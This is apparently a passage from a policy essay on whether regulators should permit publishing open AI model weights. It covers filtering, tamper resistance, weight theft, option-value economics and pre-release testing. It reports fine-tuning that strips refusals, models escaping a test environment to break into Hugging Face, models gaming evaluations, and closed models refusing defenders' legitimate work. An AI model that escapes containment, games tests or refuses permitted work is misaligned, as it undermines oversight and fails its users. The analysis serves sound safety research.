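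The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, because the models could use material they had not learned. A search engine might supply the same information. So filtering helps most against people who can't find the information themselves, and less against experts who already have good documents. The models were also about 400 times smaller than K3, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

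Results elsewhere have been weaker. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering a model's training data reduced its lead over random guessing by about a third on questions about weapons of mass destruction. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on data from 110 human viruses and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. It scored 0.6 on one prediction task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

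Filters also miss some documents, and a large model may learn something dangerous from even a few of them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a method that steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a particular group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. They tested it by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as with an earlier removal method, but the knowledge did come back. Nobody yet knows how well the method works on a model of K3's size.

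All of these methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave papers on particular viruses out of the training data and still have a useful general model. But a model's ability to break into computers is largely the same coding skill that customers want, so a filter that removed it would also remove much of the model's value.

### Training a model to resist changes

Other researchers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights until the attacks stopped working. They reported that their safeguards could survive up to 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

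Qi, Wei and colleagues later tested this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to an attack could defeat them. A defence trained against certain attacks may stop only those, and an attacker with a private copy can keep trying variations unnoticed. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) have since built a common test, *TamperBench*, which covers nine kinds of tampering and varies the settings of each attack. They used it on 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. Such testing makes it harder for a developer to claim that a defence works just because it stopped one particular attack.

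Hedlin thinks the United States should lead this research and share the results with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That's a reasonable hope, but current methods mostly make tampering slower and more expensive. This can still matter a lot, because far fewer people will restore a dangerous ability if it takes a skilled team months than if it takes minutes. But once one team succeeds, it can publish the altered weights for everyone else to use.

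A developer has to build in these protections before publication. They can reduce the harm from a mistaken approval if they last until defenders have had time to prepare.

### Stolen and leaked weights

A hosted model can also become impossible to recall if its weights leak, without any regulator having approved its release. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

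A thief might also keep the weights secret. A government that stole a leading model would probably want to use it without helping its rivals, so few copies would exist and the public would have no access. The developer still couldn't get the model back, and might not know about the theft. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways attackers could steal weights. They thought protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

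Because the weight files are large, limiting outgoing traffic can give security staff time to notice a theft. At ten megabits per second, a file as large as K3's would take about two weeks to transfer. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025 as part of its protection for model weights. They would not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

A release permit doesn't prevent theft of the weights, because it only covers developers who ask to release a model. A regulator that wanted to reduce that risk would need authority over security while the developer still holds the weights, much as the NRC oversees security at nuclear plants. Even a system built on one decision before release would therefore need continuing oversight of models that nobody has asked to release.

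Competitors can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities without taking its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. White House officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model, and Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reported that Moonshot had not publicly responded. If the accusation is true, Moonshot's K3 would retain any abilities it gained from Fable even if Anthropic shut Fable down.

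## What a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost

A wrong approval does more harm when nobody can revoke it (Premise 2). This compares approvals that can be revoked with those that can't, but a regulator has to choose between approving a release and refusing it. Refusing can also be a mistake, because it can block or delay a release that would have done more good than harm.

In the 1970s economists began to work out how to make permanent choices under uncertainty, mostly with the development of wild land in mind.

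### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs lowers its net benefits in some important cases, so an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, called a closely related result the irreversibility effect: someone who expects to know more before making later choices should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this in an experiment, and the subjects' choices strongly supported it.

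*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the reasoning in a simple form. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The planner learns what the land will be worth in the second period only just before that period starts. That value is P if the land is still preserved and D if it is developed.

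If the planner develops now, the second period brings D, however low D turns out to be. If the planner preserves the land now, the second period brings whichever of P and D is larger. On average that is worth E[max(P, D)], where E stands for the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would average P and D first and then pick the better one, which gives max(E[P], E[D]). The difference is the option value, or what it is worth to keep the choice open:

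E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The value of what a planner learns by waiting can't be negative, because a planner who has learned the truth can still do whatever looked best beforehand. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left this value out of their calculations. It doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk, but Fisher notes that a planner who learned nothing by waiting would gain nothing by postponing the decision.

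Waiting can be the wrong choice even when the option value is positive, because the planner gives up whatever development would have earned in the first period, and that may be worth more than the option value.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings benefits (B) of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 4 percent chance (p) that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also does harm (H) of 200 in each period. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous, even if the weights have not been published.

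| Decision | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no power to revoke | 20 | −380 | 4 |
| Release now, with a power to revoke | 20 | −190 | 11.6 |
| Wait one period, then release if safe | 10 | 0 | 9.6 |

The averages come from three formulas. An irrevocable release is worth 2B − 2pH, because the benefit B is certain and the harm H has probability p, and both last two periods. Waiting is worth (1−p)B. A revocable release is worth 2B(1−p) + p(B−H), because the regulator stops a dangerous model after one period. "Revocable" here means that the regulator can end the model's use, as it can with a hosted model.

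If the regulator irrevocably releases a dangerous model, the result is 380 worse than waiting, and if it makes a safe model wait, the result is 10 worse than releasing. A wrong approval is therefore 38 times as bad as a wrong delay, but the model is only 24 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. The expected loss is 15.2 from releasing and 9.6 from waiting, so waiting is better. A power to revoke halves the loss from a wrong approval to 190, which reduces the expected loss from releasing to 7.6 and makes releasing now the better choice.

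The answer may change with the probability of danger, p. Releasing a revocable model now beats waiting if p is below B/H, which is 5 percent. For an irrevocable model, p has to be below B/(2H−B), or about 2.6 percent. So if a model has a 3 or 4 percent chance of being dangerous, the regulator should allow the release now if it can revoke it later, and wait if it can't. Whether or not the release can be revoked, the regulator should allow it now if the chance is 1 percent and wait if it is 10 percent.

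The standard is stricter for irrevocable releases because the regulator can wait and learn. If it had to make a final decision now, an irrevocable release would be worth permitting at any probability below 5 percent. The chance to wait also limits the loss from having no power to revoke. A regulator without that power can still get 9.6 by waiting, only 2 less than the 11.6 from a revocable release. If it permits the release without waiting, it loses 7.6.

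### When waiting gains little or nothing

The example assumes that the truth comes out even if nobody uses the model. If only use reveals it, the regulator knows no more after waiting one period than before, and one period of release is then worth B − pH, or 2. Releasing now is worth 4, so waiting is a mistake.

Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Publishing an AI model's weights is rarely the only way to learn about its dangers, because testing and hosted access can reveal some of them. But other dangers may depend on what thousands of people do with the weights, and a regulator could wait a long time without learning about those.

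Next, suppose that the truth does come out after one period, but a rival will publish an equivalent model in the second period anyway. Waiting then can't prevent the second period's harm. Releasing now adds one period of benefits and possible harm, with an expected net value of B − pH = 2, so it is better than waiting as long as p is below 5 percent. Above that, the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefits, and waiting is better even though the rival will publish later.

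The harm may also fade over time, for example when defenders fix the software flaws that a model finds. If this cuts second-period harm from 200 to 50, an irrevocable release is worth 20 − 0.04 × 250 = 10, slightly more than the 9.6 from waiting.

In each of these cases, a wrong approval still does more damage if nobody can reverse it, so the cases don't refute premise 2. But whether a regulator should refuse for that reason depends on what it would learn by waiting and how much harm it could still prevent.

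### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considered an all-or-nothing choice between committing permanently and waiting. He confirmed the intuition that if waiting is already the better choice, the prospect of better information can't make it the worse one. Better information can raise the value of staying flexible, but it can't change the average value of a permanent commitment, because there is no later choice for it to improve.

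The answer is less clear when the choice is a matter of degree. Epstein describes a person who divides a fixed sum between spending and saving over three periods. Spending is irreversible, but the person can choose how much to spend. Before the second decision, the person learns something about future investment returns. This gives them a reason to save more at first, so that they have more to invest once they know more about returns. It also makes them better off on average, which is a reason to spend more at first. In Epstein's model, the prospect of learning leads the person to save more at first if their aversion to risk, on a standard scale, is below 1, and to spend more if it is above 1.

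In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that economists drew too broad a lesson from such cases. They say that later writers treated some conditions as necessary for the irreversibility effect when they were only sufficient, and that the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice.

Publishing one model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so Epstein's first result applies, and if the regulator will learn something useful by waiting, that counts in favour of waiting. His less clear results matter more for broad policy, such as how capable a model must be before it needs permission. A government that expects much better information and defences in two years might reasonably accept a little more risk today.

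The cautious option can also involve irreversible commitments. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied pollution that builds up over time. Someone who expects to learn more may want to emit less now, because the damage could be permanent, but may also want to spend less on pollution controls, because they can't get that money back if the danger turns out to be small. Similarly, if a developer responds to a refusal by giving up on open weights and dismissing the staff who worked on them, a later approval won't bring back the team.

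In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) uses option theory to argue that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay something for the option of preventing it later. He adds that sometimes every course of action risks irreversible harm. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, and he distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. A regulator that approves open weights loses flexibility, but a model that enabled a massacre would also cause the loss of something irreplaceable, which no option-value calculation fully captures.

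*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports few estimates of how large option value is in practice. Researchers studying Costa Rican forests found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa. The cost of committing before they could learn more came to over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

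The Costa Rican result is a warning for AI regulators, who will usually improve their decisions more by better estimating the benefits, the harm and the probability of danger than by refining the theory. In the worked example, lowering that probability from 4 to 2 percent raises the value of an irrevocable release from 4 to 12 and makes release better than waiting. Nobody can estimate the probability so precisely for a real model.

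### Marginal risk

Such a calculation should count only the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. If a search engine already gives the same dangerous advice, blocking a model that repeats it will prevent very little harm.

In a 2023 brief, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton argued that policymakers should compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* attributes much of this idea's influence to the brief. Bommasani and his colleagues thought the evidence of added danger was limited relative to the alarm in policy circles, and they cautioned against blanket restrictions. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, similarly recommended monitoring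 the evidence rather than restricting releases immediately. Both judgments are about much weaker models than Kimi K3, so they provide little evidence about whether today's releases add danger.

The regulator should also count only the benefit that a release adds to what existing models provide. Suppose that existing models already cause 80 percent of the harm in the example, so that a new release adds 40 of harm a period instead of 200. If its benefit stays at 10, the regulator can permit an irrevocable release at any probability of danger up to about 14 percent. But if existing models also provide 80 percent of the benefit, the release adds only 2 of benefit a period, and the threshold returns to 2.6 percent. People who argue that a release is harmless because similar models are already available should therefore also accept that blocking it would sacrifice less benefit.

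How much harm and benefit publishing a model's weights adds depends on what is already available. If the developer already offers the model as a hosted service, most customers have most of its benefits, and the developer can still detect and block some misuse. Publishing the weights may then add more harm than benefit. If someone else has already published an equally capable model, publishing this one adds little of either.

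Judging releases one at a time can also hide their combined effect. Suppose that each new model makes some kind of attack 10 percent easier than the model before it. Each release looks like a small step, but after ten of them the attack is more than two and a half times as easy. A decision about the tenth model should still treat the first nine as available, because blocking the tenth won't remove them. But a government setting a policy for the whole series should consider the total increase.

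### How long a refusal keeps a capability out of circulation

If open models soon match a closed one, refusing to let its developer publish the weights has only a short-lived effect. The time lag between the best closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long that effect can last.

In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. After Kimi K3's launch, Stout (2026) wrote in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the gap may now be quarters rather than years.

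Comparisons made around a big release can exaggerate how close open models are to closed ones. ComplexDiscovery reports that when Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, the model scored 57 on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, about three points behind the strongest closed model. By late September, Artificial Analysis had revised its index and the closed developers had released new models. K3 then scored 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, and Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58.

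The delay can also be longer for the ability that worries a regulator most than it is on average. The Decoder, for instance, put K3 far behind the leading models at offensive hacking. A country that blocked a leading model mainly because of its hacking skills might therefore gain more time than the general index indicates.

If release were delayed by a few months, software companies could use a hosted model to find and repair flaws before attackers got their own copies. The delay would do less to prepare for a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer.

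The gap also depends on whether developers elsewhere keep publishing, and their governments may come to share the same fears. In the worked example, two countries could each get 9.6 if both waited. If each expects the other to publish in the second period even if it waits, each has reason to release now, and they get 4. Each government's reasoning is sound given what it expects of the other, but both would do better with an agreement to wait. So a single regulator can justify permitting a release on the grounds that "someone else will publish it" only if that regulator can't change what the others do.

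### What a refusal costs

In July 2026 much of the American technology industry set out the harms of restriction in a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. ComplexDiscovery reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July, when it had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. OpenAI and Google soon signed, and by 28 July it had 77 signatories. Buytaert later counted more than 230.

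The signatories asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They argued that open weights let more companies take part in the AI economy, keep customers from depending on a single provider, and give defenders the same kind of tools attackers have. They also wanted the government to address unlawful distillation with targeted legal measures, without broad limits on the technique.

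ComplexDiscovery also points out that many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights. Anthropic, which had not signed, also had money at stake, because it earns its money from hosted models that compete with open ones.

Reduced competition is perhaps the easiest of these harms to see. Two days before the letter appeared, nearly 200 startups asked the administration not to cut off American access to Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few large American providers. Stout similarly argues that a ban would legally protect those providers from competition and give them every reason to lobby for more protection. Refusing to let one model be released does less damage than banning a whole class, but a permit system that only large companies can afford might have much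 the same effect as a ban.

A wrong refusal also hinders research, because outsiders can study a hosted model only as far as its host allows. Anyone with the weights can look inside the model and retrain it, and Hossain, Tseng and colleagues needed that access for their tampering tests. A regulator could preserve some of the benefit by letting selected researchers use the weights under supervision, but it would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

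An incident disclosed in July 2026 illustrates the argument from defence. Some of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. Those models couldn't distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. Stout adds that a $200 monthly subscription can't protect billions of devices and that locally run open models may be the only affordable way to do so.

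This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but not that they need every new one. Closed developers could also offer vetted defenders a less restricted service. In his reply to the letter, Dario Amodei said open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers.

A country that refuses its own developers permission to release models may push its companies towards foreign ones. Stout's larger worry is that firms around the world will come to rely on Chinese chips and software. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China, which found that the rule reduced the targeted imports in the short term, but that affected Chinese firms and their suppliers also spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. The study concerned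 exported goods, so it is only indirect evidence about model weights, but it shows that a restriction can have effects that outlast it.

### Can a regulator correct a refusal later?

Many people support a strict release decision because a regulator can reverse a wrong refusal next year but can't reverse a wrong approval. This is correct as far as the legal decision goes, since after a refusal the developer still has the file and can publish it as soon as the regulator agrees.

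Approving a model later doesn't restore what people lost in the meantime. A forum essay, *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, asks how far a later action could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms. Delay can eliminate the benefit. Hugging Face needed a model it could run during the attack, and permission to download one a year later would not have helped with that incident.

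AI models also lose value quickly. K3 had a successor within four months, so if a regulator had approved K3 only after a year, most developers would no longer have wanted it. In the worked example, a safe model that waits one period keeps half its value, because it is worth as much in the second period as in the first, but a real model might keep much less.

A regulator may also fail to notice that a refusal was wrong. Everyone can see a disaster caused by an approved model, but when a blocked model would have helped a hospital or a small company, nobody can identify the patients or products involved, so the regulator has less reason to reconsider. Developers can appeal, and the July letter shows that they can also organise, but the users who would have benefited may not know what they missed.

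The asymmetry between wrong approvals and wrong refusals still holds, but in a weaker form. The regulator can revise a refusal, and in most plausible cases the losses from a few months' delay are limited. A dangerous release could, at worst, cause mass death. This supports leaning towards delay when there is a serious chance of catastrophe and the regulator can realistically learn more. It gives little reason to delay a model whose likely harms are fraud or spam, because the losses from approving it are limited too.

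Even when delay is right, the regulator should account for a loss that grows over time. In the example, waiting forgoes a benefit of 10 if the model is safe, and each further period would forgo another 10. An indefinite refusal gives up these benefits without using the time to learn, so the regulator should state what evidence could change its mind and when it will review the decision.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

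In most cases, reasonable people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to publish. The decision will then depend heavily on who has to prove what.

Some versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Under the 1998 Wingspread statement, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent of an activity should bear that burden rather than the public. Under the weaker Rio version, uncertainty is no reason for inaction. Özcan and colleagues come close to the Wingspread position when they ask developers for credible evidence before release.

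There are good reasons to ask this of developers. They have the model, know how they trained it and can pay for tests. They also choose when to publish, so they can start gathering evidence early. If the government had to prove danger without access to the model, it would often fail even when the danger was real.

Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every use. Testers can show that they failed to get dangerous help from it, but a more skilled user might succeed. Strictly requiring proof would therefore block nearly every capable open model, including many harmless ones. Small developers would find it hardest to pay for the attempt. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy might protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer.

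Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* raises a more basic objection to strong precaution. Every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a refusal leaves hospitals open to attacks that a published model could have helped stop, the refusal would also fail a strict precautionary test. Anyone who applies the principle only to publication has to explain why that risk deserves special treatment. The permanence of publication is part of the explanation, but the explanation also has to include the likely size of the harm.

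Buytaert's test for blocking a release puts the burden on the government to show that a refusal would reduce the danger. This requirement is useful because officials then have to consider whether people would get an equivalent model from another country instead.

Buytaert's demand for clear evidence of catastrophic danger is harder to reconcile with the theory of irreversible choice. In the worked example, a regulator should delay the model if there is a 4 percent chance that it is dangerous. A government that had to show that the model was dangerous would have to allow its release. Buytaert could reply that officials can't tell 4 percent from 1 percent, and that they would block far too many models if they could act on such guesses. The main disagreement seems to be over whether to worry more about rare disasters that nobody can prove in advance or about a power to refuse release on suspicion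 alone.

Lawyers distinguish between a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade the person deciding, and these duties needn't fall on the same party. A regulator could require the developer of a highly capable model to test it and hand over the results, but the regulator would still have to justify a refusal by explaining why the harm it fears outweighs the benefits it would delay. A lower probability of danger could justify refusal when the possible harm is mass death than when it is fraud. This arrangement gets the evidence from the developer, who is best placed to produce it, without requiring the developer to prove that the model isn't dangerous.

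Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would make developers produce the evidence. The American federal government has so far chosen a weaker, voluntary programme. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to ComplexDiscovery, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a developer may decline to take part and publish anyway.

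## What a regulator can learn before release and only afterwards

Premise 3 is that evidence arriving after release comes too late to change the decision. This matters less the more a regulator can find out beforehand. If tests could settle whether a model was safe to publish, the regulator would lose little by having to decide only once.

### What the tests have to cover

A regulator can test a hosted model more or less as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters in place. For an open-weight model, this is only a start, because people who download the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do. They cite research which found that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so an ordinary test is likely to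 understate the danger most for the largest ones.

Better tools can also make a model more capable after release without any change to its weights. A web browser gives the model information it never learned. A scaffold, a program that lets a model plan, run commands and try again, can help it complete longer tasks. Before release, testers can only try the model with tools that already exist.

The regulator also needs to know the marginal risk, so testers have to run the same tests on models that people can already get.

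### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates poorly predict what someone could do with the model after retraining it.

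The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In the first stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities.

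For biology, the researchers then trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and internal biology data. Early tests had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. So the researchers had o3, a hosted OpenAI model, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to find hidden text. The model could use a web browser and a computer with hacking tools installed. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

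They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the biology scores in percent.

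| Test | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | o3 | Best other open model | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 | 80 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

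The score for long answers changed the most, mostly because the refusals were removed, which alone raised it from zero to 62.5. The original model could already provide much of this information but had refused to. Training helped far less with errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built data specifically for that task. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four further tests with OpenAI and found that the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average.

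On professional-level hacking challenges, the retrained model improved by less than the margin of error and stayed about three percentage points behind o3. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks unaided. More training on hacking did not help much because most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon.

Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when searching downloaded software for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

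The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little new biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

### How far the gpt-oss result goes

The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because the researchers did what a capable attacker would do and had better training methods than most attackers. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the original training data, and an attacker who trained the model on such material might gain more than the researchers did.

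Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the tasks that worried OpenAI. A model that can correct a faulty laboratory procedure might also help someone make a pathogen, but nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from its score.

The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not its competitors, so they compared its worst case with the competitors' ordinary performance. This probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, which errs on the side of caution.

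The comparison also changed during the study. According to the model card OpenAI published with the release, the researchers first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared partway through, and their scores strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little risk. If OpenAI had decided a few months earlier, the same model would have had a larger marginal risk. A one-time decision relies on the comparison at a single date, but the published model stays available as the alternatives change.

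### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty procedures and a new test built from procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online.

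METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and published its own account. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the published paper and a confidential draft, though METR says the removal did not alter its conclusions.

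METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI got from the scores to a verdict. It asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them. The criteria matter because the verdict can depend on which expert benchmark OpenAI uses. On little-known practical knowledge, for example, every model fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80 percent but beat the 80th-percentile score for individual experts, which was 63 percent. METR also notes that o3 had fallen short of the expert benchmark on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, ProtocolQA. The model later fell short on the new test of unpublished procedures too. The finding that o3 was below "High" therefore seems to have depended heavily on its weakness at laboratory troubleshooting.

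A regulator could remove some of these limits by publishing its thresholds before testing, giving reviewers more than a few weeks and letting them report without the developer's approval. These changes would make the verdict easier to trust, but reviewers would still rely on a limited set of tests.

### Testing before release in 2026

The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities had eleven days between its launch as a hosted model and the publication of its weights. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 more gradually. Tse and colleagues, whose co-authors include Z.AI staff, report that the company, citing the risk of misuse, first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

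Releasing a hosted version first gives a developer some evidence from real use while it can still withhold the weights. Users of the hosted version leave records, and they may try things that no tester thought of. But they can't retrain the model as freely as someone who has the weights, so hosted use cannot replace a study like the one on gpt-oss.

Even extensive tests may not give a clear answer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. After its evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could restrict it later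 if the doubt proved justified.

### Which attacker should the tests assume?

A test result means little without some idea of who would be using the model. A model might turn a trained virologist into a serious threat but leave a novice stuck at the first step. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker by six attributes:

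- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure;
- money;
- the time the attacker is prepared to spend.

Each attribute has several levels, and developers would choose among them before running any tests. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plan before a trial so that they can't pick the most flattering method once they have the results. A developer that described its attacker only after testing could explain away a bad result by saying few people would have the necessary skill.

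Written profiles also make gaps easier to see. The gpt-oss study specified the attacker's skills and budget fairly well, but METR points out a case it did not cover. A biology start-up with more resources than the study assumed might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and then publish the retrained model, which could be dangerous even though the start-up meant no harm.

That example shows why a single profile may not be enough. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to a developer's, and stress that people with few skills can download a model that a professional team has altered. A regulator that tested only what a novice could do alone would miss this. But a test in which a state laboratory both retrained and used the model might exaggerate the marginal risk, since such a laboratory could probably do much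 of the work without the model. For open weights, it makes more sense to assume that a skilled team does the retraining and then test how much the retrained model helps less skilled people.

### How much can a clean test rule out?

Suppose that testers try n times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would still have a 5 percent chance of happening:

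(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, so after 3,000 clean attempts the bound is 0.1 percent. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To reduce the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean attempts.

This is the favourable case, because it assumes the attempts are independent. Testers who write 3,000 variations on the same few ideas learn much less than they would from 3,000 independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues allowed for a similar problem when they estimated the 367 attempts. A model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so they counted k attempts as kᵅ independent ones, where α reflects how closely the attempts resemble each other. If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 3,000 attempts would count as about 55, and the upper bound would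 rise from 0.1 percent to more than 5 percent.

The calculation also assumes that later users behave like the testers. Attackers search for weaknesses rather than choosing requests at random, and when one of them finds a weakness, others can copy the method. Suppose one request in a million gets past a model's refusals. Testers who tried 3,000 random requests would have only a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. But if an attacker found one by searching and posted it online, everyone who copied it might succeed every time, and the model's failure rate among those people would have almost nothing to do with the rate in the test.

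With open weights, an attacker can also change the model after it has been tested. A million test attempts without a harmful output from the original would be no evidence about a version that someone later retrained.

Some models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Retraining a model to perform at its best, as OpenAI's researchers did, may reduce this problem, but testers can't be sure it is gone.

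The machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. He did not expect any amount of investment to solve this in the foreseeable future. The tests are still useful, because one successful attempt to elicit dangerous behaviour may be enough to justify refusing release, and a strong team's failure to do so is some reassurance that weaker teams would fail too. But the regulator has to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

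### How reactors keep producing evidence

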